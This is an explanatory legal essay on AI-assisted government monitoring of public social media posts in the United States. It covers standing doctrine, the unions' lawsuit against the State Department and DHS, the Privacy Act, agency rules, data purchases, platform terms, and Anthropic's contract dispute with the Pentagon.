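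In the million-account example, the software wrongly flags 9,999 people. If a court followed *TransUnion*, people whose flags never left the agency's database might have no claim over the error. If the agency shared the list with another agency, the people on it would have a better argument, but they would first have to find out that it had been shared.

### A demand aimed at one group

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided on April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court took a more generous view of injury. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded records, including donors' names, from a group that runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers. The lower courts had thought the group's federal suit premature, partly because no state court had yet ordered it to comply. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed, distinguishing a targeted investigation from the mere existence of a program,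 which was all the activists in *Laird* had been able to challenge.

The decision helps someone who receives a subpoena or a visit from agents. It helps much less for someone whose posts software has scanned along with everyone else's. Mass monitoring can therefore be harder to challenge than an investigation of one group, even though it affects far more people.

### The unions' lawsuit

*UAW v. State Department* tests how far plaintiffs can get against a program that combines mass monitoring with public threats. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers sued in New York on October 16, 2025, over what they describe as a joint effort by the State Department and DHS to find and punish disfavored opinions online. According to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders' Online Speech* (2025), they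 said the government used AI and other automated tools and had chilled the speech of thousands of their members.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* summarizes the unions' four First Amendment claims. Each claim depends on a somewhat different injury.

| Claim | What the government allegedly does | Who would be injured |
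|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint discrimination | Monitors noncitizens lawfully in the country and seeks to punish disfavored opinions | Noncitizen members who post, or who have stopped |
| Coercive threats | Threatens members in order to suppress their speech and association | Members who fall silent, and unions that lose their help |
| Privacy | Makes people in the country who reapply for visas open their profiles, and counts a refusal against them | Noncitizen members who need a new visa |
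| Right to receive information | Silences noncitizens whom other people want to hear | Citizen members and the unions themselves |

The privacy claim seems easiest to distinguish from *Laird* because the government is compelling applicants to do something. The claim about receiving information matters because citizens can bring it too, and they cannot be deported for suing.

The unions also rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies. They argue that the agencies acted arbitrarily, exceeded their statutory powers and broke the law. If the unions win on one of these grounds, the court might not need to rule on the constitutional claims. But the Act generally covers specific final decisions rather than everything an agency does in an area, so the government may dispute whether there is a single program to set aside. Its filing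 refers to the "so-called CSP", using the unions' abbreviation for "Challenged Surveillance Program".

### The government's two objections

The government asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the case without reaching the merits. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, its lawyers, Clayton and Jude (2026), argued that the unions lacked standing and that three provisions of immigration law kept the court from hearing the case.

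The government argued that the unions lacked standing because they had not identified any member whom it had surveilled or who faced a credible threat of punishment. Its reply (U.S. government, 2026), filed two weeks after *First Choice*, relied on *Laird* and argued that no member had shown an ongoing injury. This is a reasonable objection to a suit on behalf of very large memberships, most of whom are citizens with no visa to lose. But to answer it, the unions would have to name a frightened member to the agencies that the member fears.

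The three immigration provisions are narrower than they first sound:

- One sends legal questions that arise from deportation through the immigration courts and then to a federal appeals court. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that this does not bar suits by people who are not challenging a deportation order, the decision to seek one, or the process for deciding who is deportable.
- Another bars claims by or on behalf of noncitizens over decisions to start deportation proceedings, rule on cases or carry out deportation orders. In its 1999 decision on selective deportation, the Court limited this provision to those three kinds of decision.
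- The third prevents lower courts from blocking certain parts of immigration law, except for an individual already in proceedings. It restricts what a court can order more than which cases it can hear.

The government argued that an order against the whole program would interfere with its administration of immigration law. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the unions' lawyers, Hasan, Poirot and colleagues (2026), replied that the provisions did not bar the suit and that members had already been injured. Much of the alleged conduct comes before any deportation case, and a citizen who wants to read a colleague's posts will never have such a case in which to raise the issue. But by stressing visa revocations and arrests to prove that the threat is credible, the unions make their suit look more like a challenge to those decisions.

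After *First Choice*, the unions told Hellerstein that the ruling supported their standing (Smith, 2026, *Unions Say High Court Backs Standing In AI Surveillance Suit*). They later sent him the July and August rulings against the State Department. The August ruling was in *Stanford Daily*.

### What the October ruling decided

On October 1, 2026, Hellerstein denied the motion. He concluded that the unions had "organizational and associational standing" and that the court had jurisdiction.

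Associational standing lets a group sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. Hellerstein's conclusion therefore means that at least one union member had a real injury, if the unions' allegations are true. Organizational standing requires an injury to the group itself. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the group has to show that the policy interferes with its main work, and spending money to oppose the policy isn't enough.

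Unions can show this more easily than most advocacy groups. The unions alleged that frightened members had withdrawn from union activity and that the unions had redirected resources to make up for the loss. Thirty labor scholars supported them in the *Brief of Labor Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), explaining why speech matters to organizing. If members will not post about a union drive or be seen supporting one, the union loses open support it needs, much as the churches in the 1989 case lost worshippers.

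In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026), a lawyer at EFF, which represents the unions, called the ruling their first major win in the case. But Hellerstein did not find that the program is unlawful, or even that it works as the unions allege. At this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The government had moved to dismiss only for lack of jurisdiction, so he did not have to decide whether those allegations, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The government can challenge standing again once there is evidence.

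Hellerstein told the government to answer the complaint by October 16 and called both sides to a conference on October 21. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated on November 14, lists nothing after the October 1 order, though such copies can be incomplete.

### Evidence that monitoring silences people

The unions' evidence includes a survey of their members. According to EFF, among respondents who knew about the program, more than 60% of UAW members and more than 30% of CWA members said they had changed their social media activity because of it. Among noncitizens, the figures were over 80% for the UAW and over 40% for the CWA.

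These numbers make it plausible that many members have held back, but they do not show how common this is across the unions. Worried members were probably more likely to respond, and the percentages leave out people who had never heard of the program. The unions also had an interest in the result. Because members reported their own behavior, the survey can't measure how much less they actually posted.

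Studies of internet traffic avoid that last problem. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia examined 48 articles on subjects such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, which he chose using keywords that DHS had used to monitor social media. Views of these articles had been rising before Snowden's leaks in June 2013. They then dropped by at least a fifth and kept declining, while comparison articles showed no similar pattern. Marthews and Tucker found that after the leaks, people across 11 countries also did fewer Google searches for terms they might expect to get them into trouble with the U.S. government.

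Both studies recorded what people did, but people weren't randomly assigned to hear about the leaks, so other events that summer might explain part of the change. The studies also measured reading and searching, which people expect to be private, rather than public posting. Sören Preibusch, who studied web searches and browsing after the same leaks, found that interest in privacy rose briefly and soon returned to about its old level.

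Experiments give better evidence of cause. In 2016, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded a random group of participants about government monitoring before asking whether they would comment on a Facebook post about U.S. airstrikes. Those who saw the reminder were less willing to speak if they thought most Americans disagreed with them. This is good evidence that the reminder caused the change, but the study measured only what people said they would do, and only moments after they read the reminder.

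In interviews published in 2023, Amy Stevens and colleagues found that Zimbabweans who feared surveillance had changed how they communicated and whom they trusted. Such interviews can explain how fear works, but not how many people it affects. Pan and Siegel (2020) analyzed more than 300 million tweets and found that prominent critics imprisoned by Saudi Arabia posted less dissent after their release, but their followers posted more. Punishing a few people can therefore draw attention to their cause as well as frighten others, although Saudi citizens who follow dissidents may be unusually committed.

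None of these studies isolates the effect of AI reading public posts. They make it likely that some people hold back when they know the government is watching, especially if their views are unpopular or they could be punished, but they give little idea of how large the effect would be for a program like ICE's.

Better studies would only partly help plaintiffs. If researchers proved that a program had made 5% of a million authors post less, no author could use that figure alone to prove that they were among the 50,000 affected. The research could still help a plaintiff who deleted posts out of fear persuade a judge that the fear was reasonable.

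### Learning that you were flagged

Even a plaintiff with a strong claim needs to know about the surveillance to sue, and someone who gets extra questions at an airport may never learn that a score prompted the questions.

Criminal defendants sometimes learn that they were watched. In *Amnesty*, the government assured the Supreme Court that it would notify defendants before using evidence from the surveillance program in court. Prosecutors had not been doing so, and the Justice Department changed its practice only in late 2013. Agron Hasbajrami, whose case later produced the ruling on searches of stored emails, received his notice after he had pleaded guilty.

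The duty to give notice comes from a statute on foreign intelligence surveillance. No general federal law seems to require similar notice when software first flags someone's public posts. Prosecutors must disclose the posts if they plan to use them at trial, but they may not have to disclose the software score that led an agent to the account. Someone who is never charged has no right to any of this evidence.

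Public records requests have produced contracts, privacy assessments and the Los Angeles police emails. These records are more useful for understanding a program than for proving that it covered a particular person. Agencies can also withhold many records. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld the government's refusal to release documents that included internal legal opinions in a case about surveillance records, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. NSA*.

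Leaks have often revealed what official channels did not, but they tend to help only some of the people affected. A Verizon Wireless customer challenged the phone records program and won a court order. An appeals court threw out the order in 2015 because the leaked document covered a different Verizon company and he had not proved that the government had his records.

In national security cases, even a plaintiff who knows about the surveillance may be unable to prove it. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. In 2012, a judge dismissed claims that the FBI had spied on Muslims in southern California because of their religion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Court Dismisses Case Based on State Secrets Privilege*. The Supreme Court returned the case to the lower courts in 2022. In 2017, an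 appeals court let the foundation behind Wikipedia continue part of its suit over NSA internet surveillance, though not its broader claims, as EFF reported at the time. The foundation lost in 2021 because of the same privilege.

The unions may avoid that outcome because officials have publicly described much of what they do. Now that the suit has survived a motion to dismiss, the unions can ask for internal documents and question officials under oath. That process revealed the list of 5,000 protesters in the Boston case, and here it could show what software the agencies use and whether the software has flagged any union members.

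## Statutes and agency rules already in force

An agency that scores people's posts must follow the statutes and rules that govern its files, even if nobody outside the agency knows about the scoring. Most of those rules either don't restrict the use of public posts or let the agency decide what information it needs. The main exception is one sentence in the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts government records about speech even if the speech was public.

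### Records of how people use their rights

Congress passed the Privacy Act after Watergate and the exposure of COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against political groups, at a time when computers were making it easy to keep files on people. Section 552a(e)(7) forbids federal agencies to maintain any "record describing how any individual exercises" First Amendment rights, such as a file of someone's political posts. The Act defines "maintain" to include collecting, using and disseminating.

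The Act allows three exceptions:

- A statute expressly authorizes the record. White House guidelines from 1975 gave the Immigration and Nationality Act as an example.
- The person expressly authorizes it.
- The record is "pertinent to" law enforcement work that the agency is authorized to do, and falls within the scope of that work.

An agency might argue that people who post publicly authorize it to keep a record of their posts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* cites support for both sides. The 1975 guidelines let agencies keep information that people volunteer, but a Kansas court held in 1985 that a man who had published the contents of a government record about himself had not expressly authorized the agency to keep it. A public post seems closer to the Kansas case, since its author did not volunteer the information specifically to the agency.

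The Privacy Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, so most of the foreign students in the Boston case could not have used section (e)(7) to challenge ICE's reports on them, even though they had First Amendment rights. Law enforcement agencies can exempt their files from much of the Act, but not from section (e)(7), as *Bassiouni v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* explains.

### What counts as law enforcement

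Courts have read the law enforcement exception broadly. In the 1980s, the FBI opened a national security investigation of an elementary school student after he wrote to 169 countries asking for information to use in an encyclopedia of the world. In 1990, the Third Circuit dismissed his (e)(7) claim, holding that a record only has to be relevant to a lawful law enforcement activity. The Sixth Circuit had already extended the exception to intelligence and administrative investigations.

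In *MacPherson v. IRS* (1986), IRS agents kept notes and tapes of MacPherson's public speeches on tax protest, although they did not suspect him of any crime. The Ninth Circuit let the IRS keep them because they gave a complete picture of a movement in which some people were breaking the law. The court limited its ruling to those facts and noted that the IRS had put the speeches in a general file on tax protesters rather than one under his name.

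Courts disagree about whether an agency may keep its records after an investigation ends. In *J. Roderick MacArthur Foundation v. FBI* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency may keep a record indefinitely if it was pertinent when collected. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading in *Garris v. FBI* (2019). Eric Garris ran Antiwar.com, which had posted what appeared to be FBI suspect lists. In 2004, an FBI office wrote a ten-page threat assessment that described his political views and six articles by or about him and a colleague. The office also accused him of threatening to hack the FBI, when he had actually forwarded a threat his site had received. It recommended an investigation, but another office declined because Garris was exercising his right to free speech.

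Judge Wallace Tashima wrote that the FBI needed a law enforcement reason both to collect the record and to keep it. The FBI said the memo would "inform ongoing and future investigative activity", which the court found too vague. The court let the FBI keep a second memo that listed Antiwar.com among websites with information about a Halliburton shareholders' meeting, because police could use it to prepare for protests at later meetings.

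Tashima acknowledged that this rule might burden the FBI, but called that "a feature, not a bug", since the FBI could limit the burden by creating records more selectively. The burden would be far greater for an agency that scores a million people.

### A file that contains only a number

An agency that deletes each post after scoring it and stores only the username and score may still be subject to the Privacy Act. The Act treats any item of information about a person as a record if it is attached to a name or other identifier, and a username would probably count as an identifier. Subsection (e)(7) can apply even if the record is not part of an organized filing system.

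The Privacy Act's limit on records of First Amendment activity applies to a score only if it describes how someone exercises those rights, so the result may depend on what the score measures. The U.S. Department of Justice describes two relevant cases. In 1986, the Ninth Circuit held that labeling someone a "tax protester" did not describe how he exercised his First Amendment rights. A threat score alone reveals even less. In *Gerlich*, however, Justice Department job applicants alleged that an official had searched the internet for their politics and written comments about their liberal affiliations on their applications. The trial judge let their claim proceed. A database field marked "probably a Democrat" is much more like those comments than like the "tax protester" label.

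The agency could reply that its software's output is only a guess, and that a wrong guess does not describe anything the person did. Accepting that argument would have the strange result of protecting only people whom the software classified correctly.

Deleting the posts could also hurt the agency in court. In *Gerlich*, officials had destroyed the annotated applications and internet printouts. An appeals court ruled that a judge or jury could hold the destruction against the government because senior officials should have foreseen an investigation and a lawsuit.

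An agency would struggle to justify a political score as law enforcement, but a threat score might well be pertinent when the agency created it. The difference between *Garris* and *MacArthur* would then matter most for the 9,999 harmless people whom the software flagged. The agency could keep their scores under *MacArthur*, but under *Garris* it would need a continuing reason to keep them after clearing those people. It could argue that keeping the scores helps it avoid investigating the same people twice, but the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument, noting that if an agency could keep a record because it revealed no threat, it could keep "literally any record".

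### A right that is hard to use

Garris learned of the memo in 2011, when a redacted copy appeared online. He sued in 2013, and in November 2019 a judge ordered the FBI to expunge the records, according to RCFP's *Court orders FBI to expunge website records under Privacy Act*. By then the FBI had kept the memo for 15 years.

Damages are even harder to get than expungement. A plaintiff must show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully and that the record caused actual damages. In 2012, the Supreme Court ruled against a pilot who sued after one agency gave another records showing that he had HIV. It held that the Privacy Act does not allow damages for emotional distress. Someone who lost a job over a score might recover lost pay, but someone who was only frightened into silence would probably get nothing.

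### Why the communications statutes do not help

The Wiretap Act restricts the interception of communications, and the Stored Communications Act restricts access to stored ones. Neither restricts reading public posts, because an exception allows anyone to intercept or access an electronic communication if the system carrying it is set up to make it "readily accessible to the general public". The exception does not limit how many posts someone may copy or why.

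Congress defined "readily accessible to the general public" only for radio communications, so its meaning is uncertain for other kinds. The Ninth Circuit held in *Joffe v. Google, Inc.* (2013) that the exception for publicly accessible communications did not cover data that Google's Street View cars collected from unencrypted Wi-Fi networks. A signal that a stranger can capture with the right equipment is therefore not always public. But in 2006, the Eleventh Circuit dismissed a claim over an online forum that anyone could join by registering and clicking to accept its terms. Posts that require an ordinary account to view are probably public under these statutes too.

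A New Jersey federal court held in 2013 that the Stored Communications Act covered a nurse's Facebook posts because only her friends could see them. She still lost because one of those friends, a coworker, had chosen to show the posts to their employer.

### Notices and assessments before a system starts

The Privacy Act requires a federal agency to publish a notice in the Federal Register if it keeps a "system of records", meaning a group of records that it retrieves by name or another personal identifier. The agency must also limit these records to what is relevant and necessary for its work, although law enforcement agencies can exempt themselves from that requirement.

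According to *Privacy Act*, a guide by ACUS, a federal body that studies agency procedure, a database counts as a system of records only if the agency actually retrieves records by name or another personal identifier. If staff search a database of posts only by keyword or score, the agency could argue that it needs no notice, even though staff could look someone up by username.

The E-Government Act of 2002 generally requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information, with an exception for national security systems. The agency itself writes and approves the assessment, which describes the privacy risks. Outsiders have had little success suing to enforce this requirement. In 2017, the D.C. Circuit held that EPIC, a privacy group, lacked standing to demand an assessment from a presidential commission.

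Agencies have sometimes failed to meet these duties. In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that Customs and Border Protection, ICE and the Secret Service had bought access to phone location data without completing the required assessments, according to a letter from 17 state attorneys general published by the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026).

The public may also learn less about new systems. DHS staff begin a privacy review with a shorter form called a privacy threshold analysis, such as the one describing ICE's use of Giant Oak. In December 2025, the department's privacy office ordered staff to label all such forms as drafts so it would not have to release them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure*. DHS reportedly removed several career officials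 at Customs and Border Protection who questioned whether the orders were legal.

### Rules the executive branch writes for itself

The Pentagon has argued that it needs no new limits on AI surveillance. During the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that law and department policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security objects that this leaves open what counts as mass surveillance. The executive rules do little to settle that question when the information is public.

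| Rule | Treatment of public information | Limits on volume or automation |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12333, for intelligence agencies | Agencies may collect it about Americans under procedures the attorney general approves | No fixed limit |
| Defense Department Manual 5240.01 | Intelligence units may collect it for an authorized mission | Large collections can require senior approval |
| Attorney general's guidelines and FBI operations guide | Agents may search it without suspecting anyone of a crime | No fixed limit |
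| DHS social media policy | Staff may use it for authorized duties, with training and privacy review | No fixed limit |
| DHS directive on AI | No special treatment | Bans "unlawful or improper" large-scale monitoring |
| Intelligence framework on commercially available information | Covers information that agencies buy | Extra safeguards for large or sensitive sets of personal data |
| White House memo on agency AI | No special treatment | Testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses |

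Inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate violations of these rules, but people whose posts an agency collects generally can't enforce them in court. Courts sometimes make agencies follow their own rules, but internal guidelines like these typically state that they create no legal rights.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, is the basis for most of the intelligence rules. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) calls the rules made under it "database-centric". They mainly regulate what an agency collects, keeps and shares, which works well for a file that someone can find and delete. It is less clear how they would apply if an agency trained a model on posts and then asked it about the people who wrote them.

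The Defense Department's manual defines publicly available information to include anything the public can buy. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Guidelines Fact Sheet* (2016), information now counts as collected "upon receipt", so the manual's safeguards apply from that moment. Under the previous version, an intelligence unit had not collected information until it officially accepted the information for use, so it could have held any number of posts without having collected them.

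The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-15 (Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities)* (2025) sets the start of collection slightly later, when soldiers copy, save or use the information. Only viewing a public page is "research". Mass scoring would count as collection under this test, because software has to copy a post to score it. The manual requires the unit to collect no more than is reasonably necessary. It also forbids collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The word "solely" weakens that ban, since a unit can usually name another purpose.

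The attorney general's 2008 guidelines for the FBI contain a similar ban. They also let agents open an "assessment", the lowest level of investigation, without evidence of a crime, as long as it has an authorized purpose. Agents can then search public posts and commercial databases. Restore the Fourth's *AI Makes Surveillance Simple* (2026) argues that a September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence supplies such a purpose, although the memorandum creates no new legal authority. The group campaigns against mass surveillance, but its reading is plausible because the threshold for opening an assessment is low.

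The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) *Privacy Policy for Operational Use of Social Media* (2012) covers everything from first access to deletion, but it has not stopped the department from allowing more intrusive methods. HSToday's *DHS is Using Fake Social Media Profiles to Investigate Immigrants* reports that USCIS let its officers use fictitious accounts to check applicants. Wilkins's *‘Masked Engagement’* (2026) describes leaked documents about a program in which DHS agents enter private online spaces.

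The DHS directive on AI comes closest to addressing mass analysis. *DHS Releases Directive on AI Use & Acquisition* (Edwards, 2025) dates it to January 2025. According to FedScoop, the directive forbids "unlawful or improper systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale monitoring". If no other law restricts the analysis of public posts, the ban depends on what DHS considers improper. The directive's rule against using AI output as the only basis for law enforcement action or for denying benefits is clearer, but one human reviewer may be enough to satisfy it.

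DHS can also withdraw such rules quietly. In February 2025, it removed from its website a 2023 directive that restricted wide-scale monitoring by facial recognition, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website directive on face recognition and face capture technologies*.

The White House budget office's April 2025 memo requires agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. Law enforcement was the most common use on DHS's 2025 list, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The memo's stricter requirements cover only "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency could argue that software is not high-impact if it only suggests accounts for staff to read.

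Agencies make that judgment themselves, and DHS has tended to judge narrowly. The Biden administration's categories treated social media monitoring as affecting people's rights. Under those categories, DHS first classified 33% of its 2024 AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then reduced that to 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

### Buying what an agency would otherwise have to demand

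The Stored Communications Act restricts when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government. But it lets them sell records other than the contents of messages to private buyers, and it generally does not cover data brokers or the many apps that are not communications services. An agency can therefore buy data from a willing broker without the subpoena, court order or warrant it would need to compel a phone company to disclose the same data.

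The attorneys general's letter gives recent examples. Until 2025, the FBI, DHS and other agencies bought access to five billion airline ticketing records from a company owned by major airlines. In March 2026, the directors of the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed that their agencies buy Americans' location data. *Chatrie* may eventually limit such purchases, but it involved data that the government had forced Google to hand over. The Supreme Court has not decided whether buying similar data is a search.

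Agencies don't need to buy posts that anyone can read, but vendors may have copies of posts that their authors have since deleted. ICE has licensed two tools from Penlink that draw on both social media and data brokers. One tracks phones within an area on a map, and the other builds profiles of people's daily lives. In 2023, Duke University researchers found data brokers selling private information about U.S. military personnel for as little as 12 cents a record. At that price, one record on each of the million authors would cost $120,000.

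The intelligence agencies' 2024 framework is the main federal policy written for these purchases. U.S. Space Force's *SPFGM2026-14-01* (2026), one service's application of such a policy, requires units to document that a purchase supports an authorized intelligence mission, assess how sensitive the data is, and restrict access accordingly. These safeguards don't require a judge's approval. They apply only to intelligence work, so they don't cover most of what ICE buys.

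The Privacy Act applies once an agency copies purchased data into its own records. If staff only search a vendor's archive, the agency can argue that it maintains no record until someone saves a result. The Act covers contractors who run a system of records for an agency, but a company that sells the same archive to many customers may not count as such a contractor.

### State and local limits

Some of the strictest rules on political files apply to state and local police. A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, covers shared criminal intelligence systems that receive certain federal funds. Police may put someone in such a system only if they reasonably suspect that person of a crime. They may not record political, religious or social views unless the information relates directly to the crime, and they must delete or revalidate entries within five years. A covered system could not store political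 scores for a million people, though police could still read the posts or keep files in a system the regulation does not cover.

Oregon applies a similar rule to its state and local agencies, but an incident there shows how easily someone can disregard it. In 2015, an investigator at the Oregon Department of Justice tested social media monitoring software by searching for the Black Lives Matter hashtag. The search returned posts by Erious Johnson, who ran the department's civil rights unit. One post contained the logo of the rap group Public Enemy, which shows a man in crosshairs, and the investigator reported it as a possible threat to police. The attorney general ordered an outside review. Johnson sued, and the state later settled.

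Seattle has restricted police intelligence gathering by ordinance since 1979. Police need written authorization, based on reasonable suspicion, before they collect information about people's politics or religion for an investigation. An outside auditor checks the files, and people can sue the city over some willful violations. These protections are stronger than those in most federal rules.

About two dozen local governments have also passed laws on surveillance technology, and many of these laws require elected officials to approve a tool before police use it. Seattle passed an early version in 2013. The next year, its police bought Geofeedia, software that maps public posts by location, without the city council's approval. The public found out only in 2016, when a local newspaper, *The Stranger*, reported the purchase. In 2017, the council passed a broader law that clearly covers software.

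The New York City police must follow the Handschu guidelines, which came from the settlement of a lawsuit that activists filed in 1971 over police surveillance of political groups. A federal court can enforce the guidelines, and it loosened them after the September 11 attacks. They now let police search public websites on the same terms as anyone else, but require some indication of unlawful activity before police investigate political activity. Since 2017, a civilian lawyer has sat on the committee that reviews these investigations and can report violations to the judge.

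Compliance has been mixed. In 2016, the police department's inspector general found that officers had adequate grounds to open the investigations it reviewed, but that more than half the time they kept investigating after their authorization expired. Most of the people investigated were Muslim. A 2020 city law also requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, including tools for analyzing social media, but does not require the council's approval. In 2022, the inspector general found that many of the policies were too general to show how police used particular tools.

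## Limits set by platforms and AI companies

Many of the public rules let an agency decide how many posts it needs. But to analyze posts in bulk, an agency needs access to the posts and software to read them, and private companies control much of both. A platform can refuse to provide posts for surveillance, and an AI company can refuse to let its models analyze them. The companies' terms can forbid uses that no statute forbids, although the companies can waive those terms.

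### Platforms' bans on surveillance

X (2025) requires developers who use its data feed to agree not to use posts to conduct surveillance, gather intelligence or monitor protests. They must also agree not to profile people by traits such as religion or political beliefs. X's *Restricted use cases*, a plainer guide to the rules, tells developers never to infer such traits about a user or store the results.

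An agency that used X's feed to rank a million authors by inferred political party would therefore break X's rules, even though it might not violate the Fourth Amendment. Without a user's consent, X's *Developer Policy* lets developers link an account to a real person only through information the user would reasonably expect to be used that way. Developers also may not separate location data from posts to show where someone has been over time, which would produce a record much like the phone data in *Chatrie*.

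The agreement allows these banned uses if X approves them in writing, even though the guide says without qualification that X prohibits surveillance "by any entity". The agreement does not require X to tell its users about an approval. Vendors must identify their government customers to X, which can reject any of them. Vendors also may not supply posts to an agency whose primary mission includes surveillance or intelligence gathering. That seems to rule out the NSA, but ICE could say that its primary mission is law enforcement.

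Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also bans developers from using its data for surveillance. Its terms define surveillance to include processing data about people, groups or events for law enforcement or national security purposes, which would cover even a politically neutral search for threats.

Platforms have mostly enforced their rules after bad publicity. In 2016, the ACLU of Northern California published records showing that Geofeedia, whose software Seattle's police had bought, was using data from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter to help police monitor protests. All three platforms cut off its access. In 2023, Meta sued Voyager Labs, which marketed its software to police, alleging that Voyager had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data on more than 600,000 Facebook users.

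Dataminr, which sent protest alerts to the Los Angeles police, has kept its access to X's data. Silicon UK's *X ‘Selling Real-Time Data’ For Law-Enforcement Purposes* reports that Dataminr's product for police draws on X's "firehose", a live feed of everything users publish. X has argued that these alerts are not surveillance because users shared the information publicly. If that were right, a ban on surveillance would hardly restrict the use of public posts. The protest alerts would also still need another justification, because the ban on monitoring protests has no exception for public posts, though X may have approved the alerts in writing.

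The people who wrote the posts have little say in how these limits are enforced. X can audit a developer, suspend its access without notice and make it delete stored posts. A user who has deleted a post can ask a developer to delete its copy, but must first find out which developers have one.

### Scraping public pages

An agency or vendor can scrape public pages instead of using the data feed. The main federal law that platforms have used against scrapers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer "without authorization".

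hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit their jobs. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the Act probably does not cover pages open to everyone, because nobody needs authorization to view them. It also worried that platforms could otherwise monopolize information that they did not own and had made public. But hiQ lost in the end. A trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

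Scrapers who don't log in have a stronger legal position. In January 2024, a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its suit against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, because Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. In May, another federal judge in California dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data, reasoning in part that X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users.

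The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so it might not restrict those agencies even if *hiQ* were wrongly decided. An agency that scrapes from a logged-in account may break the platform's terms, but that probably would not make reading a public post a search under the Fourth Amendment.

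Platforms may limit agencies more through technical barriers, such as login walls and limits on how many pages an account can load, than through legal threats. These barriers make collection slower and more expensive, but an agency can still buy posts from a vendor that has found a way past them.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

AI companies can restrict what an agency does with posts it already has. In September 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors for federal law enforcement agencies because they wanted to use Claude for work that included surveillance of U.S. citizens. Anthropic's larger dispute was with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), which was already using Claude on classified networks.

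Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he argued that some mass surveillance of Americans is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, which can turn scattered, harmless-looking data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. This is the concern behind the mosaic theory, and a contract could address it without waiting for a court to adopt the theory.

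In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree to such a term, and the company refused.

Anthropic feared that the Pentagon would use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in doing so and called it illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If "mass surveillance" covers only what is already illegal, this assurance adds no limit beyond existing law. The Atlantic reported that the talks failed because the Pentagon still wanted to analyze bulk data on Americans, which could include search histories, location records and card transactions. These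 are not public posts, and it is unclear whether the two sides discussed posts.

In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company's products on security grounds. The department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Amodei had said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

The department also gave reasons unrelated to surveillance. Bot Mutiny reports that a senior official wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The official doubted that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". In court, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle,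 said there was a real prospect of "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had made the designations under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations, finding that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic's products and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that observers expected the government to appeal.

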